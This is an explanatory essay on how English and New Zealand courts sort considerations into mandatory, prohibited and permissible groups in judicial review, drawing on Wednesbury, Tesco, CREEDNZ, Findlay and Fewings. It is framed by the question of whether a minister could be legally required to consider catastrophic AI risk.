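# Mandatory and discretionary considerations in public law, and whether catastrophic AI risk could become mandatory

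## What a court checks when an official is said to have ignored something

Public law governs how public authorities use their powers. In this field, a consideration is anything a decision-maker might weigh, such as cost, safety, a neighbour's objection or a treaty. Some considerations are mandatory, and the decision-maker must take them into account. Others are prohibited. The rest are permissible, also called discretionary, and the decision-maker may weigh them or leave them out. Courts in England and New Zealand have worked out how to tell these apart mostly in disputes about land, public works and the environment. Leaving out a mandatory consideration is an error of law, even if the decision is otherwise sensible. The category would therefore matter if somebody complained to a court that a minister had approved a project without considering catastrophic AI risk, meaning the possibility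 that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control through misuse, accident or the system's own conduct.

Such a complaint reaches court through judicial review, which checks whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well. According to the Lexis+ overview *Judicial review*, a claimant in England and Wales may challenge an enactment, or a decision, action or failure to act in the exercise of a public function. The Administrative Court, part of the High Court, ordinarily hears these claims.

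### Who may bring a claim, and what the judge may not do

A claimant needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter. According to *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), people will generally have one if the conduct being challenged directly and adversely affects their legal rights or obligations. A campaigning organisation may also have one if it has particular expertise and sues in the public interest, but it will normally have to show genuine involvement in a specific subject. For example, Friends of the Earth and the climate charity Plan B Earth were among the claimants against a third runway at Heathrow in the litigation that ended with the UK Supreme Court's decision in *R (Friends of the Earth Ltd) v Heathrow Airport Ltd* (2020).

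Claimants must also start promptly, and within three months at the latest, or six weeks for decisions under planning legislation. These limits run from the date of the decision, even if the claimant heard about it later. A judge then decides whether the claim can go ahead, and will generally refuse permission if the claimant had another adequate way to challenge the decision, such as an appeal.

A judge hearing a full appeal may be able to ask what the right answer was, but a judge conducting judicial review may not. The usual authority for that restraint is the Court of Appeal's *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation*, decided in 1947 and reported in 1948. The Sunday Entertainments Act 1932 had made it legal for cinemas to open on Sundays and allowed councils to attach whatever conditions they thought fit. The council of Wednesbury, a town in the English Midlands,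 licensed a cinema on condition that it admitted no child under fifteen on a Sunday, with or without an adult. The owners argued that this was unreasonable and that the council should at least have let in children who came with a parent.

Lord Greene held that the owners had misunderstood the court's role. Parliament had given the choice to the council in general words and had provided no appeal. He observed that some courts might want to keep every child out of Sunday films and others might take the opposite view. A judge who chose between those positions would only be replacing the council's opinion with another, and the council had local knowledge and experience.

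### Flood risk, jobs and the applicant's religion

Suppose an Act of Parliament forbids anyone to run a factory on a riverbank without a licence from the local council. The council may grant or refuse a licence as it thinks fit, but it must have regard to the risk of flooding. A paint manufacturer whose owner is a Methodist applies for a licence to run a factory that would employ two hundred people.

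Flood risk is a mandatory consideration because Parliament wrote it into the Act. If the councillors grant the licence without considering it, they have made an error of law. Lord Greene's formula in *Wednesbury* also covers matters that a statute requires a decision-maker to consider "by implication", so if the Act had no flooding clause but was plainly meant to protect riverside homes from floods, a court would very likely reach the same result.

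The council must not consider the owner's religion. The Act does not list prohibited considerations, but its subject is industry on riverbanks, and the owner's religion has no bearing on that. Lord Greene held that an authority must disregard a matter if the subject and general interpretation of the Act make clear that it is not relevant. Councillors who refuse the licence because they dislike Methodists act unlawfully, even if the flood maps would have given them a good reason to refuse.

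Jobs are a permissible consideration, meaning that the Act neither requires nor forbids the council to consider them. A council may treat two hundred jobs as a strong point in the applicant's favour, or it may decide that employment is not its concern when it licenses riverbanks and leave jobs out. Either approach is lawful, so it does not help a disappointed applicant to prove only that nobody at the meeting mentioned jobs.

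English courts used to disagree about when an omission makes a decision unlawful. James Findlay's *Failure to take account of a material consideration* (Cornerstone Barristers, 2020) describes two schools of thought. Under one, from the Court of Appeal, a judge would quash a decision if the omitted matter might have made a difference. Under the other, an omission counted only if the decision-maker had a duty to consider the matter. The Supreme Court chose the second in 2020, in a Green Belt case brought by the brewer Samuel Smith. That is the better rule for anyone who accepts Lord Greene's reasoning, because almost any relevant fact *might* have made a difference, and a judge who could quash on that basis would in practice be deciding what the council must consider.

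The three groups took their familiar form in a 1995 case about a ban on deer hunting. But a council is not always free to ignore a matter just because the Act does not mention it. If the paint factory would stand just upstream of the town's only drinking-water intake, it is hard to imagine a rational council failing to consider drinking water. Judges use the phrase "so obviously material", from a 1981 New Zealand case, to describe a matter that the decision-maker had to consider for this reason. The test depends on rationality, which has a particular and rather demanding meaning here.

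### Irrationality

Lord Greene pointed out in *Wednesbury* that lawyers used the word "unreasonable" loosely. They often applied it to an official who had ignored a mandatory consideration or relied on an irrelevant one. But it also described a decision so absurd that no sensible person could think it lay within the authority's powers. He borrowed the example of a teacher dismissed because she had red hair. That decision is both absurd and based on an irrelevant consideration, and Lord Greene remarked that "all these things run into one another".

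Lord Greene nevertheless ended with two separate questions. The first is whether the authority took into account something it ought to have left out, or left out something it ought to have considered. If the authority passes that test, the court may still intervene where the conclusion was "so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could ever have come to it". This is irrationality, or *Wednesbury* unreasonableness. He said that proving it would require "something overwhelming", and the cinema's owners fell far short. The council was entitled to consider the health and morals of children and had done so, so the owners could only complain that it had reached the wrong conclusion.

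The test for irrationality is still hard to meet. Solicitors Journal's *Secretary of State succeeds in section 3C leave documentation challenge* reports a 2025 appeal about migrants whose permission to stay had run past its expiry date while they waited for a decision. The High Court had found it irrational of the Home Secretary not to give them digital proof of their status. The Court of Appeal held that introducing electronic visas in stages was not irrational. The test is whether any reasonable authority could have acted as the Home Secretary did, yet experienced judges disagreed on the same facts, so a conclusion about rationality may not be as obvious as somebody claims.

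### Weight, and the road that Witney did not get

In English law, the court decides whether a matter is relevant, and the official decides how much weight to give it. The leading authority is *Tesco Stores Limited v Secretary of State for the Environment and Others* (1995), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court.

Witney, a town in Oxfordshire, had one bridge over its river and severe traffic jams in the centre. The county council wanted a £6.6 million relief road with a new crossing but had no realistic prospect of public money. Several companies wanted to build a superstore outside the centre, and the planners thought there was room for only one. Tesco offered to pay for the entire road. A planning inspector found the merits of the competing sites finely balanced and recommended Tesco's. The Secretary of State overruled her and gave permission to Tarmac,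 a developer associated with Sainsbury's. He accepted that a superstore would generate slightly more traffic than offices that already had permission, but the increase would be less than 10 per cent. He therefore considered the connection between the shop and the road tenuous, and under his published policy Tesco's offer was no reason to prefer its site.

Tesco went to court, relying on a planning statute that required the decision-maker to have regard to all "material considerations". It argued that the Secretary of State had treated the offer as if it did not count. A deputy High Court judge agreed and quashed the decision, but the Court of Appeal reinstated it and the House of Lords dismissed Tesco's further appeal. Lord Keith read the decision letter closely and found that the Secretary of State had considered the offer with some care but given it little weight. Lord Keith held that the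 courts decide what is relevant, but the decision-maker may give a relevant matter whatever weight he thinks fit, short of irrationality.

Tarmac argued the opposite, that the offer was not a material consideration at all, because the superstore would have been acceptable without the road and an offer could count only if it made an otherwise unacceptable scheme acceptable. Lord Hoffmann rejected this test because a judge applying it would first have to decide whether the superstore was acceptable on its own, which is a planning judgment. He plainly had some sympathy for Tesco, and called its argument that Witney would now get its superstore and no road "perfectly respectable". But the choice between getting the most for the town and treating rival developers evenly belonged to the Secretary of State.

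Tesco also argued that a material consideration must carry at least some weight. Lord Hoffmann dismissed the distinction between very little weight and none as "a piece of scholasticism". An authority may lawfully give a matter no weight if it has rational reasons, but it acts unlawfully if it forgets the matter or wrongly believes that the law or government policy forbids it to consider the matter.

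For the riverside factory, this means councillors have done their duty if they read the flood report, note that the site floods once in several centuries and give the point no weight. They breach that duty if they never open the report, even if they would have given it no weight after reading it. The council may choose to leave jobs out of its decision. But if it does so only because its solicitor has wrongly advised that the Act prohibits considering employment, it has misunderstood its powers, and a court can make it reconsider.

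The distinction protects decision-makers a great deal, because a claimant who establishes that a matter is mandatory wins only the right to have it considered.

### What follows if the claimant wins

The usual remedy is a quashing order, which sets the decision aside. Ordinarily the decision is then treated as if it had never had any effect, although in claims begun since 14 July 2022 the judge may postpone the quashing or limit its effect on the past. The court will generally send the matter back to the public body for a fresh decision. According to the Judiciary's guide, a judge can substitute a decision only where a court or tribunal made the original one, made an error of law, and could have reached only one answer without that error, so the power doesn't cover decisions by councils or ministers. The paint manufacturer's neighbours may therefore win their case, and the council may still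 grant the same licence again after properly considering the flood report.

A claimant who shows that an official acted unlawfully may still get no remedy. Remedies in judicial review are discretionary, and a judge may refuse one because, for instance, the claimant delayed and a remedy would now cause substantial hardship, or because it would serve no practical purpose. Since April 2015, the High Court must also refuse relief if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. This rule is in section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which was added by the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015. A judge may override it for reasons of "exceptional public interest", but must certify that such reasons exist. A defendant can also raise the point at the start, when the judge is deciding whether to give permission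 for the claim.

On its face, this could defeat many claims that an official ignored something, because public bodies will nearly always argue that they would have made the same decision anyway. Heathrow Airport Ltd made that argument about the third runway, and the Court of Appeal rejected it before the case went to the Supreme Court.

A 2025 Court of Appeal decision shows why authorities often fail when they argue that the outcome would have been the same anyway. Ms Hippolyte, whose parent belonged to the Windrush generation of Caribbean migrants to Britain, applied for indefinite leave to remain under a scheme for such families. The Home Office refused because she had not lived in the country continuously. It never considered making an exception, although the law allowed it to. The High Court judge agreed that this was unlawful but, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?*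 (2026) recounts, refused relief because he thought the outcome highly likely to have been the same. The Court of Appeal reversed him. Natasha Jackson, in *The "highly likely" test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, notes that this was the first time an appeal court had overturned a refusal of relief on that ground. The Home Office had filed no evidence of how it would have used its discretion, so the judge had been speculating. The Court of Appeal observed that where an authority has not exercised its discretion at all, the test will "often be difficult or impossible" to satisfy.

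Similar reasoning applies to the council that forgot about flooding. If its files contain a survey from the time showing the factory site far above any recorded flood, a judge may well conclude that the councillors would have granted the licence anyway, and the neighbours will get no remedy. If the evidence on flooding is mixed, the judge would have to guess how much weight the councillors would have given it, and since *Tesco* weight has been for the councillors to decide.

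## The New Zealand smelter case that set the test (CREEDNZ, 1981)

The words "so obviously material" come from a dispute about an aluminium smelter. At the end of the 1970s, oil crises had damaged New Zealand's economy, and trade with Britain had shrunk after Britain joined the European Economic Community. Robert Muldoon's National Party government expected a surplus of electricity and offered it cheaply to attract large industrial projects that would use a lot of it. A consortium called South Pacific Aluminium took up the offer and in December 1980 chose a site at Aramoana, at the mouth of Otago Harbour near Dunedin.

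*Why Did the Aramoana Smelter Not Proceed?* (Stewart, 2026) describes a plant that would have cost almost a billion dollars. It would have used more electricity than urban Wellington and Christchurch together, or just under a sixth of all the electricity sold in the country in the year to March 1980. The site included a rare salt marsh and lay a few hundred metres from a breeding colony of royal albatrosses. Dunedin's mayor was strongly in favour. Opponents declared Aramoana an independent state, set up a border post and sold passports. They also founded a separate body, the Coalition for Rational Economic and Environmental Development in New Zealand (CREEDNZ), to go to court.

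### The fast track

Ordinarily a developer needed consents from several authorities under several Acts, but the *National Development Act 1979* let ministers move a project onto a quicker route. The developer applied to the Minister of National Development with papers that included a statement of the project's economic, social and environmental effects. The Cabinet could then apply the Act to the project through an Order in Council, a formal order that the Governor-General makes on ministers' advice.

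Ministers first had to consider that the project was a major work likely to be in the national interest. They also had to consider the project essential for at least one of four purposes: the orderly use of New Zealand's resources, self-sufficiency in energy, a major expansion of exports or replacement of imports, or significant new employment. Finally, they had to consider it essential to decide promptly whether to grant the consents.

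The Order only started the process. The Commissioner for the Environment then invited public submissions and audited the developer's environmental report, and the Planning Tribunal held a public inquiry and made a recommendation. Ministers made the final decision, and could depart from the recommendation if they gave Parliament written reasons. The Tribunal could not consider whether the project met the fast-track criteria, so ministers alone decided that. Anyone challenging an Order had 21 days to start proceedings in the Court of Appeal, whose decision could not be appealed.

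South Pacific Aluminium applied in March 1981, and the Cabinet put the smelter on the fast track at the end of April. Boyle's (1986) sociology thesis, *The National Development Act 1979*, is sharply critical of the Act but quotes Cabinet papers and the judgment at length. It shows how carefully ministers chose their grounds. The consortium had claimed that the smelter was essential for exports, employment and the use of resources, including electricity. The Cabinet accepted the first two claims. According to a Cabinet memorandum, the Order did not mention resources because that criterion could be interpreted in contradictory ways and the project needed to satisfy only one of the four criteria.

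### What CREEDNZ complained of

*Smelter move to be contested*, a report of 30 April 1981 in the newspaper archive Papers Past, reports that CREEDNZ's chairman, Richard Thomson, disputed the consortium's figures. The consortium expected to earn $150 million a year in overseas funds, but Thomson cited studies suggesting that this might be overstated by as much as 100 per cent. The consortium also promised 27,000 jobs, while Paul van Moeseke, an economist at Otago University, put the figure at 6,000. Thomson also said that the project did not need a fast track, because even under normal procedures the smelter would be built before there was any electricity to run it.

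In *CREEDNZ Inc v Governor-General* (1981), the coalition argued that affected property owners should have had a hearing before ministers advised the Governor-General to make the Order, that ministers had made up their minds in advance, and that they had failed to take relevant considerations into account. The last claim is hard to prove when ministers meet in private. But *Court rules against Govt*, another Papers Past report, records that in June 1981 two environmental groups, in a separate challenge, persuaded the Court of Appeal to order the government to produce the Cabinet papers to the judges.

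### Why the challenge failed

Justices Cooke, Richardson and McMullin heard the case over four days and rejected every ground on 15 July 1981. The same day, in the companion case *Environmental Defence Society Inc v South Pacific Aluminium Ltd (No 3)* (1981), they rejected an argument that ministers had misapplied the requirement of promptness.

The judges repeatedly relied on Parliament's purpose. Cooke J answered the demand for a hearing by pointing out that the Act was meant to streamline the process, so some rights would inevitably be lost. Richardson J looked at the Act's structure. Parliament had required public notice at later stages but not at this one, and had told the minister to consult the regional council but created no general right to be consulted. He inferred that Parliament had deliberately kept the public out of this stage, and that a judge who added a hearing would frustrate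 the Act's purpose.

CREEDNZ had better evidence that ministers had made up their minds. It produced newspaper reports from the winter of 1980 in which the Minister of Energy, Bill Birch, said a decision had been made to proceed. The court accepted that the government had decided by the end of July 1980, nine months before the Order, that the smelter should be built. Richardson J held that this did not invalidate the Order because, under an Act about projects of this size, ministers could be expected to negotiate with developers and show support for their plans before any application arrived.

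He took a similar approach to the criteria. He held that "essential" was an unusually emphatic word that set an exacting test, but that ministers had to apply it to the circumstances and options before them at the time. The court could ask whether ministers had considered what the criteria made relevant, but whether the smelter would achieve the statutory goals was a policy question for the government. Much of what Thomson had told the newspapers was about policy in this sense. A minister who believes the developer's export forecast over a professor's has still considered exports, even if the professor turns out to be right. McMullin J, the third judge, agreed that the challenge failed.

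The smelter was never built. Alusuisse, the Swiss partner in the consortium, withdrew less than three months after the judgment, as aluminium prices fell. Stewart argues that the protesters also played a part, and notes that even unsuccessful lawsuits had worried the consortium because delay was expensive. Parliament repealed the fast track through the *National Development Act Repeal Act 1986*. Lawyers still cite the case, mainly for a few sentences by Cooke J on when a decision-maker must take a consideration into account.

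### The three steps in Cooke J's passage

In *CREEDNZ*, Cooke J wrote that a court will hold a decision invalid for ignoring a consideration only if the Act "expressly or impliedly identifies" it as one that the authority is legally obliged to weigh. Because the duty can be implied, a judge may find one that Parliament did not spell out, but it must still come from the statute.

Cooke J then rejected two arguments that a claimant would naturally make. It is not enough that ministers could properly have considered the matter, or that many people, including the court, would have considered it if the decision had been theirs. A judge may therefore be sure that a sensible minister ought to have asked about something and still have to uphold the decision. A claimant in that position would often have won under the rival English approach, which the Supreme Court rejected in 2020.

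The third step is an exception. Cooke J wrote that some matters will be "so obviously material to a decision on a particular project" that ministers must consider them directly. The phrase "on a particular project" means that a matter may be optional for most projects but compulsory for one. Electricity demand, for example, hardly matters to a decision about a canning factory but would be difficult to leave out of a decision about the Aramoana smelter.

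Cooke J based the exception on the statute. He wrote that anything less than direct consideration of these matters "would not be in accordance with the intention of the Act", not that ignoring them would be absurd or that no reasonable minister could do it. On his wording, the exception is one way a statute can "impliedly" require something. Parliament writes in general terms and cannot foresee every project, so the facts of a project may show that those terms cover a matter nobody mentioned when the Act was passed.

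There is some tension between the second step and the third, because the judge must decide what is obviously material without relying only on their own opinion about what matters. The best answer is that the judge has to derive it from the Act. Judges will sometimes deceive themselves and find in the Act whatever they would have wanted to consider. The word "obviously" gives some protection, since a matter is probably not obvious if the judge needs a long argument to show that Parliament must have meant it to count.

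### Inferring a duty from an Act's purpose

In April 1981 Michael Moore, the Labour opposition's environment spokesman, told reporters that the smelter might use so much power that the country would have to dam many North Island rivers to replace it. He said the government had "not even contemplated" the point. Suppose that was true, and ministers had approved the fast track under the National Development Act without thinking about electricity. CREEDNZ would still have had to persuade the judges that Parliament had impliedly required ministers to consider it.

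The Act did not list the effect on the electricity supply as something to consider. The closest it came was self-sufficiency in energy, which was only one of four alternative purposes, and ministers had not relied on it. A lawyer for the government could add that Parliament named considerations when it wanted them taken into account. It told the Tribunal to take into account everything that would have counted under the ordinary consent procedures, and told ministers to take the Tribunal's report into account before the final decision. On this view, where the Act named no consideration, ministers were free to choose what to consider.

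But ministers could apply the Act only if they considered the smelter likely to be in the national interest. A smelter that takes nearly a sixth of the country's electricity affects every other user, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge the national interest without considering that. The inference is stronger because the Tribunal could not examine whether the project met the national-interest criterion. If ministers ignored the effect on other users, nobody else in the official process had the job of considering it. A court could reasonably conclude that Parliament, having reserved the question for ministers, meant them to consider its most obvious part.

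The argument is weaker for the salt marsh and the albatrosses. Parliament had provided for an environmental report, public submissions, an audit and a public inquiry after the Order, and ministers would have the results before they granted any consents. A duty to investigate the marsh thoroughly before the process began would have duplicated those stages and delayed a decision that Parliament wanted ministers to take promptly. The application came with a statement of environmental effects, which suggests that ministers were supposed to know about the marsh in outline, but that is a much lighter duty than an environmental group would want.

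A statute's purpose can therefore count against a claimant as well as help one. Richardson J refused to add a public hearing because it would slow a procedure designed for speed, and the same reasoning applies to an implied duty to consider something that would take months to study.

A claim that ministers had ignored the smelter's demand for electricity would in any case have failed on the evidence. In September 1980 Birch had signed a memorandum that committed the government to supplying the smelter, and the government brought forward its dam-building on the upper Clutha river to do so. CREEDNZ relied on this history to argue that ministers had prejudged the project. But the same history shows that they had thought about electricity for months, which made it harder to argue that they had ignored it.

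### The prisoners who brought the passage into English law

A New Zealand judgment can persuade an English judge but does not bind one. Cooke J's passage gained authority in England through the House of Lords' decision in *Re Findlay* (decided in 1984, reported in 1985).

In October 1983 the Home Secretary told the Conservative Party conference in Blackpool that he would make it harder for serious offenders to leave prison early. He gave Parliament the details that November. Prisoners serving more than five years for violence or drug trafficking would get parole only in genuinely exceptional circumstances, or for a few months at the end of a sentence if supervision was likely to make them less dangerous. Some murderers, including terrorists and those who killed police officers, could normally expect to serve at least twenty years. He had consulted the Parole Board about how to carry out the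 policy, but not about whether to adopt it.

Four prisoners, Findlay, Hogben, Honeyman and Matthews, challenged the policy. They argued that it had ended their expectation of release fairly soon, and that the Home Secretary had ignored a relevant consideration, the Parole Board's view. The two judges of the Divisional Court disagreed, and the Court of Appeal rejected the challenge by two to one.

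The House of Lords unanimously dismissed the appeals. According to *Chapter 8 Notes on key cases*, student notes published by Oxford University Press, Lord Scarman adopted Cooke J's statement of the law and held that the Home Secretary could decide for himself whether the board's view was relevant to the policy. Lord Scarman accepted that the board could offer useful advice. But he thought that a minister who answers to Parliament and the electorate was closer to public opinion than the board or the judges, and that the minister had to judge how much early release the public would accept.

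The parole legislation gave the board an important part in individual cases. For example, the Home Secretary could release a prisoner serving a life sentence only if the board recommended it. Under Cooke J's test, the prisoners needed to find a similar requirement for the making of general policy. A body with so much responsibility for individual releases surely had something to contribute to policy, as the prisoners could argue. But this showed at most that the board's view was sensible to consider, and Cooke J had held that this was not enough.

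English lawyers have used the passage ever since. The legal database vLex lists 235 cases under *CREEDNZ Inc. v Governor-General*. In one of them, from 2004, Laws LJ describes the New Zealand decision as reaching English law "via" *Findlay*. In New Zealand, the legal scholar Janet McLean called the technique Cooke J's "most potent legacy to administrative law", as quoted in Knight's *Simple, Fair, and Discretionary Administrative Law*.

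The exception is not always stated in its original wording. The Oxford notes say the law requires a consideration where the statute identifies it or where leaving it out would be *Wednesbury* unreasonable. This makes the test what a reasonable decision-maker could do, instead of what Parliament intended. The two versions often lead to the same result, since Parliament rarely means to let ministers be unreasonable. They can differ when the Act implies that ministers must consider something a reasonable minister could still have left out. If ministers had ignored the smelter's demand for electricity, a judge applying Cooke J's words would decide whether Parliament had intended them to consider it. Under the *Wednesbury* version, the ministers would win if any reasonable minister could have left electricity out.

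Cooke J would probably have disliked the change. Knight records Cooke's long campaign against *Wednesbury*, which he called an "unfortunately retrogressive decision" when he sat in the House of Lords in 2001. He thought its language exaggerated and preferred to ask simply whether a reasonable authority could have reached the decision. Those remarks came up to twenty years after the smelter case, so they are weak evidence of what he meant in 1981. His wording in the case itself, which refers to the intention of the Act, is better evidence. The UK Supreme Court nevertheless treated the exception as a test of irrationality when it ruled on Heathrow's third runway in 2020.

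## The deer-hunting ban and the three kinds of consideration (Fewings, 1995)

The best-known English version of Cooke J's test comes from a dispute about stag hunting. Somerset County Council owned Over Stowey Customs Common, about 148 acres of the Quantock Hills. The Quantock Staghounds had hunted there since 1917, according to *Case precedent*, a digest of the litigation. On 4 August 1993 councillors voted 26 to 22 for a resolution, moved by the council's leader, to ban hunting deer with hounds on the common. The council banned it mainly because it involved "unacceptable and unnecessary cruelty" to the deer.

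Many other councils were doing the same. Midgley (1994) reported in *Judge opens way for return to hunting on council land* that the Conservatives had lost control of all but one county council at the elections of May 1993, and that 35 counties in England and Wales now had bans. The League Against Cruel Sports counted 154 local councils with bans. A good deal of land was therefore at stake when William Fewings, Master of the Quantock Staghounds, and two other representatives of the hunt applied for judicial review. The British Field Sports Society was already preparing challenges elsewhere.

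### A power to buy land

No statute specified what the council had to consider when deciding whether to let a hunt cross its land. Its authority came from section 120(1)(b) of the *Local Government Act 1972*, which on its face only allows a council to acquire land by agreement for "the benefit, improvement or development of their area". The common had been council land since 1921, and in 1974 the council appropriated it for (formally assigned it to) amenity purposes. According to Casemine's summary of the appeal, *R v. Somerset CC Ex p. Fewings (Quantock Staghounds)*, the case proceeded on the basis that section 120(1)(b) governed the management of the land as well as its purchase.

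The judges therefore had one short phrase to interpret. A new footpath would plainly benefit the area, but it is much less obvious whether ending cruelty would, or whether it would benefit only the deer and the people who disapprove of hunting them.

### Laws J and the question nobody asked

Mr Justice Laws (Laws J) quashed the ban in the High Court on 9 February 1994. His reasoning, as summarised in *Law Report* (Tan, 1994), began with the difference between a council and a private owner. A farmer who dislikes hunting can keep hounds off the land for that reason alone, but a public body has no such rights and may act only to fulfil its statutory duties. The 26 councillors therefore needed section 120(1)(b) as authority for the ban, and nobody had drawn their attention to it.

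Laws J then held that the majority's moral objections could not justify the ban as a measure for the area's benefit, improvement or development. The council could have banned hunting if it had reasonably concluded that a ban was objectively necessary as the best way of managing the herd, or if there were objective grounds for thinking that the area's amenity required it. In his view, the belief that hunting was morally repulsive had nothing to do with either question, and he found that the majority had no other basis for their votes.

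He accepted that councillors could take moral considerations into account under some statutes, but only where the moral element was "part and parcel" of the purpose for which Parliament had conferred the power. A power to license sex shops might be an example. Section 120(1)(b) did not confer such a power, because a decision under it had to rest on an objective judgment about the estate and not on "free-standing moral perceptions".

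The council replied that Parliament must have meant to give it more freedom than an unelected body because its members were elected. Laws J rejected this argument. He said that Parliament would use unmistakable words if it wanted a local body to regulate other people's morals, and that whether to ban hunting was above all a matter for Parliament itself.

That last point is weaker than it seems, because Somerset had not tried to stop anybody hunting on other people's land, and private landowners turn hunts away without regulating anyone's morals. His argument about the source of the council's power is stronger, because it applies whatever one thinks of hunting. A council that owns land for the benefit of its area has to consider what would benefit the area, even if a private owner need not.

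The hunt could return to the common at once, and the council faced legal costs estimated at £50,000. In May 1994 Tony Baldry, answering in Parliament for the Secretary of State for the Environment, said the government understood the ruling to mean that a council's power to control hunting depended on the powers under which it held the land, and on any local Acts, byelaws and covenants that applied (Hansard, 1994). Two councils with the same objection to hunting might therefore be in different legal positions if they had acquired their land under different statutes.

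### The Court of Appeal divides

In March 1995 the Court of Appeal dismissed Somerset's appeal by two to one, upholding the order that quashed the ban. Sir Thomas Bingham, the Master of the Rolls (the senior judge of the court's civil side), and Swinton Thomas LJ were in the majority, and Simon Brown LJ dissented.

The council argued that "benefit" was a broad word that covered the welfare of wildlife and ethical objections to hunting. It said its members were entitled, and possibly bound, to consider what the judges called the "cruelty argument". The hunt answered that Parliament had regulated deer hunting only recently, in the Deer Act 1991, and that the council was trying to outlaw something Parliament had left lawful. The hunt also said that the council had behaved as if it were a private landowner.

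The two judges in the majority accepted that last criticism, holding that the council had failed to apply the statutory test and had overlooked the legal limits on its power. This was a more basic mistake than forgetting one relevant fact. Councillors had debated whether hunting was cruel, when the Act required them to decide whether a ban would benefit the area. Deciding whether hunting is cruel may help answer that question but does not settle it.

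Swinton Thomas LJ's view on cruelty was close to Laws J's, and he objected that the decision rested solely on moral repugnance. Sir Thomas Bingham's position is less clear. Casemine reports that he, too, thought moral opposition was not a proper ground under section 120(1)(b), but also that the court left open whether a similar ban could be based on proper statutory considerations. He did not need to go as far as Laws J to dismiss the appeal, because if the councillors never asked whether the ban would benefit the area, it was unlawful even if they could have weighed cruelty in answering that question. It would therefore be unsafe to cite the appeal as deciding that a council may never consider cruelty under this section.

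Simon Brown LJ thought the statutory words were wide enough to include ethical considerations and animal welfare. He held that councillors, as representatives of their community, could bring its moral concerns into a judgment about what benefits the area. On this view cruelty is not prohibited, and it fits most naturally among the permissible considerations, because he said councillors could consider it without saying they had to. The council suggested that its members were possibly bound to consider cruelty, which would have made it mandatory.

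His view has some merit. People use a common partly for pleasure, and if most of them are distressed by what happens there, it is reasonable to say that the common is worth less to the area. But on this reasoning, almost any strong opinion could become a "benefit" once enough councillors held it, and the statutory phrase would then place little limit on what a council could do with its land.

The hunt also complained that, before voting, councillors had not considered what an immediate ban would do to the management and conservation of the herd. The complaint was serious because the hunt took part in the Quantock Deer Management and Conservation Group, and its supporters described its role there as vital. Laws J had treated management of the herd as one of the few things that could justify a ban. On appeal, the majority nevertheless saw no sufficient reason to quash the ban for this omission,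 since the council could deal with the consequences afterwards.

It was also hard to prove why the council had voted for the ban. The 26 councillors who supported it may have had different reasons, and an offensive speech by one of them is little evidence of the others' reasons. The court referred to a 1915 case, *R v London CC, ex p London and Provincial Electric Theatres Ltd*, which showed that isolated improper remarks in a debate are not enough to invalidate a decision. This did not save Somerset's ban, because moral opposition was the main reason for it rather than one councillor's isolated remark, and there was no sign that anyone had asked the statutory question in different words.

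### Simon Brown LJ's three groups

Lawyers now cite *Fewings* less for its ruling on hunting than for one paragraph of Simon Brown LJ's dissent. Laws J had written of a decision-maker who fails to consider "all and only those considerations material to his task". Taken literally, that phrase allows only two kinds of consideration, material ones that an official must consider and immaterial ones that the official must ignore. Either every council deciding about hunting would have to consider cruelty, or no council could consider it.

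Simon Brown LJ corrected this by dividing considerations into three groups, in a passage that the UK Supreme Court quoted in its Heathrow judgment of 2020:

- Mandatory considerations are those "clearly (whether expressly or impliedly) identified by the statute" as ones "to which regard must be had".
- Prohibited considerations are those "clearly identified by the statute" as ones "to which regard must not be had".
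- Permissible considerations are those that the decision-maker may take into account "if in his judgment and discretion he thinks it right to do so".

He added that decision-makers have "a margin of appreciation" in choosing what should play a part in their reasoning. The phrase means an area of free choice that a court will respect.

The definitions of both the mandatory and the prohibited groups include the word "clearly", so if the statute leaves real doubt about a matter, the matter is permissible. This helps to explain why Simon Brown LJ disagreed with Laws J about cruelty. Simon Brown LJ's formula requires a clear indication before a judge may forbid a council to consider something, and a phrase as general as "the benefit, improvement or development of their area" does not clearly exclude very much. Laws J instead wanted clear words before he would let a council rely on its moral views.

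Simon Brown LJ's passage became the standard statement of the law even though he was dissenting, and a dissent does not bind later courts. The passage did not depend on the points that divided the court, which were what section 120(1)(b) meant and whether the councillors had applied it. He relied on Cooke J's test from *CREEDNZ*, which the House of Lords had approved ten years earlier in the parole case *Findlay*. His version was easier to use because a judge could ask which of the three groups a disputed matter belonged to. The Supreme Court called it a "useful summation of the law" in the Heathrow case in 2020, where the parties did not dispute the basic approach.

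Two of the barristers in the High Court in *Fewings* later helped settle that law as judges. Robert Carnwath, who appeared for the hunt, gave the Supreme Court's judgment in the Samuel Smith case in 2020. Philip Sales, one of the council's barristers, co-wrote the Heathrow judgment later that year.

### What the three groups leave out

Simon Brown LJ's paragraph on the three groups in *Fewings* omits Cooke J's exception for "so obviously material" matters. Read alone, it would allow an official to ignore anything that the statute has not clearly identified.

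The omission did not matter in *Fewings* because nobody needed the exception. The hunt's main complaint was that councillors had relied on something they should have ignored, and its secondary complaint about the herd failed. The omission matters more to a claimant who says that a minister had to consider catastrophic AI risk under an Act that does not mention it. On the three groups alone, that claimant cannot win unless the Act impliedly identifies the risk. Otherwise the risk is a permissible consideration, which the minister can leave out.

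In 2020 the Supreme Court made the exception for obviously material matters a test of irrationality. It kept those matters in the permissible group, so decision-makers are no longer always free to ignore a permissible consideration.

### When a moral objection is lawful

If Somerset's councillors had voted again after the appeal, the lawfulness of a new ban would have depended on their reasons. A resolution that banned hunting as wicked would have been unlawful, because it would have repeated the original mistake. If councillors had instead found that horses and hounds spoiled the common for walkers, and had banned hunting to protect the area's amenity, even Laws J would have had no objection in principle. Some of them might privately have cared far more about the deer than about the walkers, but that might not have mattered if amenity was a genuine reason for the ban. However, Laws J was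 willing to examine motives, and a judge might well have been suspicious if the council had raised the effect on walkers only after losing in court.

A harder case is a resolution stating that a ban would benefit the area because most local people find hunting on the common distressing. Simon Brown LJ would presumably have upheld it. Laws J might have said that the council was still imposing its moral opinions, even with majority support. The resolution would probably be lawful if the council had evidence of the distress and had considered how it affects people's use of the common. The councillors would then be answering the statutory question, with local moral feeling as one of the relevant facts.

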